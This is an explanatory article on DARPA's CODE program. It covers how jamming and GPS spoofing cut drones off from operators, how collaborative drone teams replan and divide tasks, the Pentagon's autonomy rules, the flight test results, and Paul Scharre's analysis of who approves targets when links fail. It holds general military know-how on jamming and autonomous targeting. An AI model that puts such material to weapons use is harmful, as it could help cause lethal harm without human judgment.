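# DARPA's CODE program: jammed communications as a driver of drone autonomy

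## How jamming cuts off a remotely controlled drone, and why DARPA began CODE

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE, was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology projects for the US military. DARPA invited bids for it in April 2014 and handed the results to the Navy in 2019. The program produced software that lets a team of existing drones carry on a mission under one human commander in a denied environment, an area where an enemy blocks or degrades radio communication, satellite navigation or access.

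The designers of an armed drone must decide in advance what it will do if it loses contact with its operators, including whether it may choose a target. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre used CODE to show how losing communications forces militaries to make that decision. Scharre, a former sniper in Afghanistan, led the group that drafted the official US policy on autonomy in weapons while a civilian analyst at the Pentagon. From 2014 he ran a project on the subject at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

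### What a remote crew needs from its radio links

Crews on the ground flew the remotely piloted aircraft of the early 2010s, such as the Predator. According to *CODE*, DARPA's page on the program, most of these systems needed continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, with numerous analysts working from the data the aircraft radioed back. The sensor operator pointed the camera and, on an armed aircraft, aimed the laser that guided the missile. The analysts studied the video and told the crew what they thought it showed.

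The command link was the radio connection between a drone and the humans who directed it. It carried commands to the aircraft and video back, with the video taking up much more data. A pilot could in principle steer without the video, but nobody could identify a target without it. Once the aircraft was over the horizon from its ground station, both the commands and the video passed through a satellite. The aircraft also depended on GPS, the American satellite navigation system, to work out where it was.

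Jamming means transmitting radio energy so that a receiver cannot make out the signal it needs. To stop commands from reaching a drone, an enemy must jam the receiver on the drone or on the satellite that relays them. To stop the drone's video, the enemy jams the receiver at the ground station or on the satellite. To stop navigation, the enemy jams the drone's GPS receiver. A subtler attack on GPS is spoofing, in which the enemy transmits counterfeit signals that cause the drone to compute a false position.

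Designers program a drone with lost-link behavior, which it follows when its control link breaks. Usually the aircraft first holds course or circles for a set time in case the outage is short, perhaps climbing to get a clearer radio path. If the link stays down, it flies a route that the crew loaded earlier, either to a point where controllers can regain contact or all the way home. Some small drones hover, land or cut their engines instead. A reconnaissance aircraft may finish a planned route and bring its pictures back.

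A drone must know its position to fly a stored route, so jamming GPS and the command link together does more harm than jamming either alone. Without GPS, the drone estimates its position from inertial sensors, which track its accelerations and rotations, and the error in that estimate grows by the minute. Even if the drone follows the route perfectly, this saves only the aircraft, because any part of the mission that required a person's judgment is over.

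### Why a short link is so much harder to jam

How badly a jammer hurts depends mostly on distances. In free space a transmitter's energy spreads over a growing sphere, so the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. That holds for the wanted signal and for the jamming alike. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_{\text{link}}}{d_{\text{jam}}}\right)^2$$

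Here $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the powers of the jammer and of the friendly transmitter, $d_{\text{link}}$ is the distance from the friendly transmitter to the receiver, and $d_{\text{jam}}$ is the distance from the jammer to the receiver. Doubling $d_{\text{link}}$ or halving $d_{\text{jam}}$ quadruples the jammer's advantage.

GPS is vulnerable to jamming under this formula. Its satellites orbit some 20,000 kilometers up, and each one's beam toward Earth is about as strong as the signal from a 500-watt transmitter radiating equally in all directions. A one-watt jammer 50 kilometers from the drone is 400 times closer, so its signal arrives roughly 300 times stronger than the satellite's. GPS receivers tolerate considerable interference because they search for a known code pattern, but a jammer of a few hundred watts is neither large nor expensive by military standards.

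The same formula can quantify a comparison that Bradford Tousley, the director of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, drew for Scharre between a communications link of 1,000 miles and one between two missiles flying 300 meters apart. Assume that all the transmitters, including the jammer, have equal power and that the jammer is 100 kilometers from the receiver in both cases. Over the 1,000-mile (1,609-kilometer) link, the jamming arrives about 260 times stronger than the signal. Between the missiles, the signal arrives about 110,000 times stronger than the jamming. The two signal-to-jamming ratios differ by a factor of (1,609,000 / 300)², or about 29 million. That is 75 decibels, where every ten decibels is another factor of ten. The factor is the same at any jammer distance, as long as that distance is equal in both cases. If the missiles used one-watt radios, a jammer 100 kilometers away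 would need about 110 kilowatts to match their signal.

Real links differ from this picture, mostly in ways that shrink the gap. The Earth's curve blocks the line of sight between a ground station and an aircraft 10 kilometers up once they are about 400 kilometers apart, so a 1,000-mile link goes by satellite. Dish antennas concentrate the signal, and the drone's dish points upward, away from jammers on the ground. A ground station can also transmit with far more power than a missile can. If the stronger transmitter is worth 30 decibels and the dishes another 30, the short link's advantage falls from 75 decibels to 15, which is still a factor of about 30. With 10 kilometers between the aircraft instead of 300 meters, the advantage would start at only 44 decibels, and the same corrections would eliminate it. Coding that spreads a signal over many frequencies helps any link that uses it. The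 assumption that the jammer is equally far from the receiver in both cases is the least troubling, since the receiver that needs the commands is on an aircraft over hostile ground either way.

So the 29 million figure is an upper-end illustration, but it does support the practical conclusion that drones flying fairly close together can often keep exchanging data after they lose the long link home. Jamming can then cut a whole team off from its human operators while leaving the team intact. The single-aircraft routine of circling and going home makes poor use of a team that can still communicate.

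### DARPA's two reasons for the program

DARPA published its CODE solicitation on April 25, 2014, with Jean-Charles Ledé as program manager. Its officials expected future conflicts to be "much less permissive" than recent ones, with enemies contesting the electromagnetic spectrum and targets that move, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). American drones had spent the previous decade over Afghanistan and Iraq, where nobody could seriously interfere with their radio communications. DARPA considered most of them poorly suited to conflict with a better-equipped enemy.

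DARPA began CODE to reduce the number of people needed to operate drones as well as to counter jamming. An aircraft that requires a pilot, a sensor operator and a roomful of analysts is expensive to deploy in large numbers, even without jamming. *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (DARPA, 2015) described the aim as going from several people per aircraft to one person commanding six or more. Ledé compared the drones to wolves, which hunt in packs with little communication, and named a smaller "crew bench" and less dependence on high-bandwidth links as goals. Both goals led to collaborative autonomy, in which several drones divide and coordinate tasks among themselves under one person's supervision. This reduces communication with the ground, so fewer people are needed there and an enemy has less to jam.

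The overlap makes it hard to say how much of CODE was a response to jamming. DARPA's published descriptions start with the burden of continuous control, then describe contested spectrum as compounding it. By February 2016 the agency had added dependence on satellites to these problems. *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2016), a DARPA budget document for Congress, lists less reliance on "space assets for navigation and communication" among the program's goals, along with lower cost and better survival of small aircraft.

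DARPA was also paying for work to protect the communications link, while CODE aimed to make drones less dependent on it. In late December 2013, four months before the CODE solicitation, the agency asked industry for radios and networks that would resist jamming and be hard to detect, under a program called Communication in Contested Environment (C2E). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for C2E electronic warfare program for jam-resistant stealthy communications* (2014) reported that officials expected growing numbers of drones and networked weapons to require larger networks, and enemies to have better equipment for attacking those networks.

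DARPA's 2014 solicitation for CODE offered contractors $54.3 million over three phases: $14.3 million for analysis, architecture and design, $15 million for detailed design and first flights, and $25 million for three series of flight tests that would run through the end of 2018. The 2016 budget document has a larger total of $76.6 million over three years, with $19.0 million for fiscal year 2015, $28.5 million for 2016 and $29.0 million for 2017. Both totals are small by Pentagon standards. The difference between them does not indicate an overrun, because the solicitation covered only the money offered to contractors, while the budget covered the whole effort, and its 2017 figure was still a request.

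In DARPA's descriptions of CODE, the drones would recommend actions and a mission commander would approve or reject them. The same descriptions said that CODE-equipped aircraft would find targets and engage them "as appropriate under established rules of engagement." The two statements are consistent while the communications link works. If the link fails, what the drones may do depends on the rules for autonomous weapons.

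### Degrees of human control, and Directive 3000.09

Writers on the subject classify weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon can engage without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement. Scharre's example of this last kind is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one when it finds it. Supervised, on-the-loop systems are much more common. In 2018, Scharre counted more than thirty nations with such systems, which defend ships and bases against salvos of rockets and missiles that arrive too fast for people to handle one by one.

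If an enemy jams the link to a drone with a human in the loop, the drone cannot attack any new targets, because no approval can reach it. A drone with a human on the loop can keep attacking, but its supervisor cannot stop it while the jamming lasts.

The Pentagon's own categories are close to these but not identical. They come from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued on November 21, 2012, and reissued in January 2023. The directive defines a semiautonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the semiautonomous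 category with "in the loop" and the supervised one with "on the loop," but the terms correspond only loosely. For example, a fire-and-forget missile is semiautonomous because a person picked its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch.

The categories depend on who chose the target, however well the weapon steers itself toward it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, describes a commander who sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for them one at a time, it is unclear whether a human has still selected the targets. With a working communications link,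 the drones could refer the decision to the commander.

Since 2012, the directive's central rule has required designers to build autonomous and semiautonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The rule neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control of it. In June 2026, an official nevertheless told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator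 had always been in the loop under the directive, though the text doesn't guarantee this.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does require testing and a special approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar trio must approve it again before fielding. The review exempts semiautonomous weapons; supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against materiel targets such as incoming missiles; and non-lethal, non-kinetic systems aimed at equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. It is hard to tell how much the procedure has restrained anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed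 weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers.

The 2012 text explicitly required that if an uncrewed platform carrying a semiautonomous weapon lost its link, the weapon not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits that sentence but keeps much of its effect. A drone that starts picking its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with both semiautonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior review unless another exemption covers it. The 2023 glossary also lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, and designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failure. The same entry adds that this does not mean cutting risk to its lowest "by never engaging targets."

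The 2023 revision otherwise changed little of substance. It set up a working group to support the reviews and tied the use of artificial intelligence in weapons to ethical principles the department had adopted in 2020. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the rewrite, had said beforehand that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023).

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive again within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. Just Security reported that the update was still pending on July 24, so the 2023 rules applied at least until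 then.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would write the policy's human-judgment standard and review process into law. The draft would require weapons to allow supervision by human operators and include methods for intervention or termination. A stop command sent by radio would not satisfy the purpose of that clause for a drone whose communications are jammed. The limits would have to be programmed into the drone before takeoff, such as a time after which it may no longer attack or a boundary it may not cross.

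## How CODE drones worked as a team, and what the flight tests showed

With CODE, a mission commander gave goals to a team of drones, and software on the aircraft assigned each one its tasks. In an example from DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), the commander circles a few aircraft on a display and says "This is Group 1," then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software forms a sub-team from those aircraft and splits the search among them. It also reassigns the group's earlier tasks to the other drones.

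The display then shows the new plan and how it might affect the mission's other objectives. Rules set before the mission determine whether the software carries out the plan at once or waits for the commander's approval, and they matter most when the command link fails.

The commander did not steer any of the aircraft. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, who helped set up the system on the test drones, describe it in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (2017). CODE ran on its own computer aboard each drone and sent commands in a standard NATO message format. A second small computer blocked any forbidden command, such as one to destroy the aircraft, and translated the rest for the existing autopilot, which still flew the drone. To put CODE on a different drone, engineers would in principle need a new translator but not a new flight control system.

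CODE drones processed sensor data on board, so an aircraft could send its teammates a target's position and probable type instead of video. It could still send some pictures to the commander. Scientific Systems Company's *Active Collaborative Automatic Target Recognition (ACA)* (2020) describes software that sent an operator only short, high-priority clips. The company, a CODE contractor, demonstrated the software in tests run by Raytheon, another CODE contractor. The paper's summary does not mention CODE, but it describes 30 live and virtual aircraft, which matches the size of a 2018 CODE test.

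Under the older practice, a drone that lost communications reverted to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). It could not change that mission in response to anything it had detected since the crew loaded it. CODE vehicles that lost communications instead "retained mission plan intent," according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). This seems to mean that the team kept the commander's last goals and priorities and went on replanning to meet them. If an enemy radar appeared in the search area, for example, the drones could route around it and reassign any ground that one of them could no longer reach. DARPA also wanted them to be able to recruit other CODE drones from friendly forces nearby.

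### The main behaviors

By mid-2016 the two lead contractors, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, had selected about 20 autonomous behaviors between them. DARPA's February 2016 budget document to Congress names the most important ones but does not explain how they worked, so the explanations here are general.

Drones can navigate without GPS by timing radio signals to measure their distances from one another. A drone that knows the positions of three teammates and its distance from each can compute its own position. The team will still drift off course together unless some members get a position fix from outside the team, perhaps from a landmark or by flying beyond the jammer's reach.

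Drones can also relay messages, replacing one long link with several short ones that are harder to jam. The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission Using An AI* reproduces a DARPA diagram in which some drones serve as relays and navigation aids. These drones keep a crewed aircraft linked to other drones attacking targets inside the denied area.

Synchronized search combined different types of sensors. One drone might detect a radar's transmissions and get a rough bearing, and a second could then point its camera along that bearing. Once the team had found a target, it was supposed to keep tracking it and identify it more precisely. Another behavior timed several aircraft to reach a moving target simultaneously from different directions, which makes the target harder to defend.

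If the enemy shot down some of the drones, the software would reassign their targets in order of priority. A drone heading for a minor target might divert to a major one that had been assigned to a lost drone. This depended on what DARPA called "terse" communication protocols, which used short messages to share data and divide tasks.

Ledé, who had moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory by 2019, described CODE's concept as "play-based tactics." As in team sports, a play assigns roles in advance, and the software can fill those roles with whichever aircraft are available. He said this made it relatively easy to create new tactics from one mission to the next. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) had already applied the idea to drone teams, and the firm that employed Miller and Funk later became a CODE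 contractor. It is unclear whether CODE's plays came from their work.

### Dividing a search by auction

The Pentagon has not published CODE's algorithms, so the following made-up example uses a generic auction to show how drones can divide a search without a leader.

Drones A, B and C must search three areas that lie in a line: North, Center and South. Flying from North to Center takes six minutes, flying from Center to South takes eight, and searching any area takes ten. The software on each drone bids the number of minutes it would need to reach an area and finish searching it. These are the opening bids:

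| Drone | North | Center | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| B | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The lowest bid wins, so A takes North. A would have to finish North before starting another area, so its bids for the other two go up, from 18 to 28 for Center. B then takes Center with a bid of 13, and C takes South with 14. The team will finish in 14 minutes.

Suppose C crashes just after the start. A and B stop receiving its messages and bid for all three areas again. A wins North and B wins Center, as before. B also wins South, because it could finish there at minute 31, after Center, while A could finish there only at minute 36, after North. The search takes 17 minutes longer than planned, but the two drones still cover all three areas, and nobody on the ground has to intervene.

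In a better plan, B would fly straight to South while A searched North and then Center, and the team would finish at minute 28. An auction that awards one area at a time can miss such a plan, but it is quick and requires only a few numbers from each aircraft.

In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) study a more developed method of this kind, in which no aircraft acts as auctioneer. Each aircraft keeps a list of the best bid it knows of for each task and which aircraft made it. It compares lists with its neighbors and gives up any task on which another aircraft has outbid it. In simulations, having aircraft transmit only when their lists had changed cut the number of messages by up to 52 percent. If the aircraft have accurate information about their surroundings, the method guarantees at least half the best possible score. The proof that the aircraft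 will all agree assumes the network stays connected.

A jammer can break that assumption. If A and B can't receive each other's messages, each will award itself all three areas, and they will search the same ground twice. That only wastes time and fuel, but if they were attacking targets, both might strike the same one and leave another untouched. A and B also can't tell whether a silent C has crashed or is merely jammed. Drones designed to work as a team in a denied environment therefore need rules for working with teammates they can reach only part of the time.

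### From simulation to China Lake

CODE's first phase took place in simulation and, according to Ledé, demonstrated the "potential value" of collaborative autonomy. In the second phase, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon each led a team that put its own version of the software on the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light propeller-driven drone. The teams flew at the Navy's China Lake range in California in April and May 2017, with two major test events per team. DARPA's plan for this phase called for one or two live aircraft at a time, along with several virtual aircraft, or simulated drones.

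Scheidt and colleagues give the most detailed public account of how the testers created a denied environment. They used the White Force Network, a system from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) that fed simulated events into the drones' software during flight. In a typical scenario, a drone followed a route into the test area, avoided obstacles, circled points of interest and met a simulated jammer. When the drone came within the jammer's range, the network deleted incoming messages before CODE could read them, and the testers transmitted no actual jamming. To simulate the loss of GPS, the network added a growing error to the position that CODE received. The autopilot kept the true GPS position for safety, and a filter corrected CODE's commands so that the aircraft still flew where CODE was directing it.

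This was a reasonable way to test whether the software could cope with missing messages and a false position, but it could not show whether the drones' radios would keep working near a real jammer. CODE depended on links between nearby drones, and in these tests the simulation determined which messages got through. The radios were ordinary commercial models.

The Tigersharks also had a separate control link to a ground crew, including a pilot and a sensor operator. If that link failed for longer than a set time, a switch disconnected CODE from the aircraft so that the crew could follow the usual procedures for regaining contact. Any test range would want this precaution, but it meant that even when the 2017 flights tested CODE without communications, the safety crew could still reach the drones. The extra crew also makes the flights poor evidence that CODE would reduce the number of people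 needed.

Scheidt and colleagues concluded that this phase had demonstrated the collaborative autonomy needed to operate without communications or GPS. Ledé was more cautious. In DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), he said the flights had exceeded their objectives for setting up the infrastructure and showed "promising progress" toward the capabilities DARPA wanted. The published evidence fits his description better. Scheidt and colleagues report that the test system met its requirements and mention persistent trouble with firewall and port settings, but give no measurements of how well either team's drones did their missions.

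### The Yuma tests

DARPA chose Raytheon to complete the software in the third phase, which moved to the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In 2018 the team spent three weeks there on ground and flight tests with up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft. A mission commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they then had to navigate and to search for, locate and engage targets behind a simulated air defense system. According to DARPA, the scenarios denied communications and GPS "for extended periods."

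Scheidt and colleagues explain that the virtual aircraft ran the actual CODE software, so up to 30 copies of it worked together in the 2018 tests. This is good evidence that the software could coordinate a fairly large team, at least over simulated links.

The evidence about finding targets is weaker. For the third phase, the testers planned to insert simulated targets after the step in which automatic target recognition software identifies military objects in sensor data. If they kept to that plan, CODE received each simulated target's identity and location without having to pick it out of an image. These targets would therefore not have tested one of the hardest parts of the job, telling a tank from a truck under a camouflage net.

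DARPA also reported that, in scenarios without communications, the drones engaged pop-up targets, which appear during the mission and are not assigned beforehand. Nobody could have approved such a target individually while the simulated link was down. The weapons and targets were simulated, and DARPA did not state what the commander had authorized in advance.

The final demonstration, at Yuma in February 2019, consisted of four runs. Six Tigersharks took off one by one, and the testers activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to see how well the drones could continue without communications or GPS. DARPA reported as many as 14 virtual aircraft, whereas Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program’s Success* gives 24. The laboratory may have taken that number from the 2018 tests, since its account repeats some of DARPA's wording about those tests.

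The Tigersharks had about one-tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that were meant to use CODE. The testers scaled down the simulated threats to match, which kept the tactical problem similar. But computing time and radio delays do not change with airspeed. If a team needs five seconds to agree on a new plan, a drone flying ten times as fast will cover ten times the distance in that time.

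DARPA reported that the drones in the 2019 demonstration met their mission objectives. Neither DARPA nor Johns Hopkins APL published how many objectives the drones met in each run, how often they misidentified a target or how often a person had to step in, and no later public evaluation appears to provide these figures. The Yuma tests therefore show that the software could keep a team working through simulated jamming, but not how reliably.

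People close to the tests were cautious about full autonomy. *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (D'Amico and Young, 2018), written by two managers at Johns Hopkins APL, lists fully autonomous drones of the smallest class as feasible in the near term, but not those in the three largest classes, which include the Tigershark. Young managed robotics and autonomy programs at APL, including its work on the White Force Network. When the laboratory demonstrated strikes in its earlier work on autonomy, a human confirmed them.

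### The Navy takes over, and General Atomics flies CODE on a jet

Naval Air Systems Command took full ownership of CODE later in 2019. It had already built a repository of the program's algorithms and a laboratory for developing them further. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at the command's aircraft division, offered the software and development tools to the rest of the Defense Department. Young said in 2019 that there were "several ongoing spin-offs," but he did not name them.

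The best-documented later user is General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), which makes the Predator. On October 28, 2020, it flew CODE on its Avenger, a jet-powered drone much larger than the Tigershark. GA-ASI (2020) reported that the software controlled the aircraft's maneuvers for over two hours without traditional pilot input. An operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer, and CODE coordinated the Avenger with five virtual aircraft to search for other aircraft. The company had written new behaviors for this search because DARPA had aimed CODE mainly at targets on land and at sea.

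The flight supports DARPA's claim that engineers could move CODE from one aircraft to another and add tactics to it. It does not show how CODE performs under jamming, because GA-ASI did not report cutting off communications or GPS, and the operator's instructions reached the aircraft over a military data link.

In a two-hour flight on January 28, 2022, GA-ASI again combined one real Avenger with five simulated ones. When a simulated enemy aircraft entered the search area, a machine-learning algorithm chose which Avenger would leave the group to follow it, according to GA-ASI (2022). The company then began using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. That September, Trimble's *Advanced AI Agent Flies MQ-20A With Sensor Payload* reported that an AI pilot trained this way had flown on an Avenger for 30 minutes, and that the aircraft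 had also flown with CODE.

On December 14, 2022, GA-ASI used CODE together with learned pilot programs. The programs flew a real Avenger around simulated threats and paired it with a virtual Avenger to chase a target. GA-ASI (2023) said CODE's role was to help the programs communicate with the simulation system. This was a smaller role than in 2020, when CODE steered the aircraft.

GA-ASI presented the December flights as preparation for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the drones the Air Force plans to fly alongside crewed fighters. The company paid for the flights, and they do not show that the Air Force's aircraft use CODE. Other programs may have adopted parts of CODE. For example, Scientific Systems Company reported up to $3.5 million in funding from Raytheon to put its target-recognition software on the Coyote, a small Raytheon drone, under a different DARPA program.

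Even the Navy has used other software. NAVAIR (2026) announced a demonstration in which two target drones flew autonomously using Hivemind, a product of the private company Shield AI.

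## Who approves the target when the link fails: Scharre's reading of CODE

Scharre makes his argument about jamming in chapters 3 to 7 of *Army of None*. Advanced militaries will jam radio links, so drones that fight them will sometimes be out of contact. A drone that can return to base can also patrol a wide area for targets nobody has located in advance. If it finds one while out of contact, its operators cannot tell it what to do. Someone must therefore decide before takeoff what the drone may do, even if the decision is only that it must not shoot.

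Scharre lists what a military might program a drone to do when its link fails:

- fly home
- take pictures and bring them back
- strike fixed targets that a person approved before takeoff, as a cruise missile does
- attack new targets that it comes across
- shoot back if an enemy fires on it
- shoot first

A drone that flies home, takes pictures or strikes only approved targets leaves the choice of target to a person, while one that attacks whatever new targets it finds is an autonomous weapon. Shooting back is harder to classify. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told Scharre about sitting in an Israeli tank while its defensive system intercepted a rocket-propelled grenade. Kendall said engineers could also automate fire at whoever had launched the grenade. That might save the crew from a second shot, but it could kill anyone in the line of fire.

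In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre gave North Korea's mobile missile launchers as an example of a new target. The launchers move so that nobody can know their positions in advance, and in a war the United States would badly want to find them. A drone limited to approved fixed targets could not attack a launcher it came across.

### A missile that commanders did not want to fire

Weapons that search for their own targets have existed for decades, yet few militaries have bought them. To explain why, Scharre examines the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which the US Navy kept in service from 1982 to 1994 but never fired in combat. TASM could fly over the horizon, search for Soviet ships and attack one without human approval.

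Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on TASM, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire." The missile could fly farther than the launching ship's sensors could detect targets, so an aircraft usually had to find the target first, and the target could then move. A ship traveling at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles half an hour after the last sighting, and about 2,800 after an hour. TASM could search such an area, but it could not reliably distinguish a warship from a merchant ship. McGrath thought commanders might accept that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Union but were unlikely to get approval in anything less.

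He was also reluctant to waste the missile, because a ship carried only a few and a TASM that found no target was lost. Scharre argues that drones change this calculation because a drone that finds nothing can land with its weapons unused and go out again the next day.

However, reusability solves only the problem of waste. A drone that can't tell a warship from a merchant ship is no safer than TASM, and if it searches for longer, it will meet more merchant ships. When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most like in a future weapon, McGrath chose a datalink so that he could send the missile updates in flight, but jamming cuts that link.

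### What Scharre found in CODE

DARPA wanted CODE's drones to find and engage "mobile or rapidly relocatable targets," whose positions nobody could program in advance. To work out who would approve the attacks, Scharre studied DARPA's public descriptions, its technical instructions to developers and two videos.

A video from May 2016 shows the commander's display. The commander draws a box on the map, directs four groups of aircraft by name, and sends one of them, Disco Group, to search for and destroy all antiaircraft artillery in the box. As the drones find suspected targets, they suggest what each one is, and the commander confirms it, which does not authorize an attack. Disco Group then proposes a strike on what it has identified, with 90 percent confidence, as an SA-12 surface-to-air missile system. The display includes a photograph and a diagram of the likely damage, with a hospital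 just outside the damaged area. A human is clearly in the loop, since the commander approves the strike by clicking "Yes."

In the other video, two teams of aircraft fly to attack a surface-to-air missile that a person has selected. On the way, a "critical pop-up target" appears, and Team A diverts to attack it while Team B continues to the original target. The commander supervises but does not separately approve the new attack. Scharre concludes that the human was on the loop for pop-up targets, like a coach who can call a time-out when the quarterback changes the play.

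Supervision also requires a link, so neither video shows drones attacking a pop-up target while completely cut off. Scharre inferred that possibility from the pop-up video and CODE's purpose of operating through jamming. He wrote that the program "appears to allow for the possibility" of such attacks and, later in the book, that there was no indication of full autonomy. DARPA later reported that CODE drones engaged simulated pop-up targets without communications. That report is stronger evidence than either video, but it does not show what the commander had authorized beforehand.

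DARPA's instructions to developers are consistent with either arrangement. DARPA asked for a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset" that would let the commander exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," the flexible standard in Directive 3000.09. In image analysis, a "chip" is a small picture cut from a larger one, so the "chipset" was probably a set of target snapshots. If so, DARPA expected a person to look at targets at least when the link could carry pictures.

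### How much communication does approval need?

DARPA told developers to count on a link of no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, about the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997. That is far too slow for the high-definition video drone crews were used to, but Scharre points out that people are very good at recognizing objects in poor images. He estimates that an untrained person can pick out a truck or a military vehicle in a snapshot of 10 to 20 kilobytes.

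A kilobyte is 8 kilobits, so the snapshot contains 80 to 160 kilobits and takes 1.6 to 3.2 seconds to send. Scharre rounds this to one image every two to three seconds. The calculation extends easily to more targets and worse jamming:

| Link to the commander | One image | Six images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kilobits per second | 1.6–3.2 seconds | 10–19 seconds |
| 5 kilobits per second | 16–32 seconds | 96–192 seconds |
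| No link | Impossible | Impossible |

A yes-or-no answer requires almost no data. Real links would be somewhat slower than the table suggests because they also carry error correction and other messages.

Whether the delay matters depends on how long the target will wait. A person can approve all the targets in time if

$$\frac{8ns}{b} + t_h \le T$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $s$ the size of each in kilobytes, $b$ the speed of the link in kilobits per second, $t_h$ the time the person needs to decide, and $T$ the time before the chance to attack is gone. Suppose six 20-kilobyte images arrive over a link jammed down to 5 kilobits per second, and the commander then spends ten seconds on each. The process takes 192 + 60 = 252 seconds. That is soon enough for missile launchers that will stay parked for five minutes but too late for launchers that will leave in three.

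A person can therefore still approve each target when an already slow link loses nine-tenths of its bandwidth. For targets that stay put for a few minutes, jamming forces the choice Scharre describes only if it cuts the link completely, or nearly so, until the target moves. Kelsey Atherton, who reported Scharre's calculation for C4ISRNET in November 2018, concluded that lower bandwidth encourages autonomy. That is true of flying and searching, since nobody can steer an aircraft by occasional snapshots, but much less true of approving targets.

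A snapshot gives the commander less to judge by than video. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that software might become better than people at telling whether someone is holding a rifle or a rake. Deciding whether a person with a rifle is an enemy fighter is harder, because civilians in some places carry rifles to guard against thieves. A crew that has watched the person on video for an hour might know, but a commander who has to approve or refuse the strike from one blurry picture might have little basis for either decision.

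### Losing contact without choosing a target

A weapon does not have to choose its own targets even when its communications link is cut completely. Scharre's best example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which DARPA developed with the Navy and the Air Force to fly up to 500 nautical miles. Some critics described it as artificial intelligence outside human control. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had encouraged this view by using "autonomous" three times in its description of the missile. The company dropped the word after a *New York Times* article in November 2014.

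In Lockheed's video of LRASM, a satellite finds a group of enemy ships and a sailor launches missiles at a particular cruiser. The missiles enter an area without communications or GPS and detour around two unexpected threats. Near the end, one missile detects five objects, narrows them to three that could be its target, and picks the one that matches the cruiser. Scharre considers LRASM semiautonomous because, although it does a great deal without human help, a person chose the ship before launch.

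The line between semiautonomous and autonomous weapons can be thin. In one mode of Britain's Brimstone missile, a pilot fires several missiles into a defined area and they divide the vehicles there among themselves. Scharre also classes this as semiautonomous, because Brimstone can't loiter and the pilot must already know that a group of targets is there. He writes that putting the same seeker and software on a drone that could patrol the area would make the drone an autonomous weapon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

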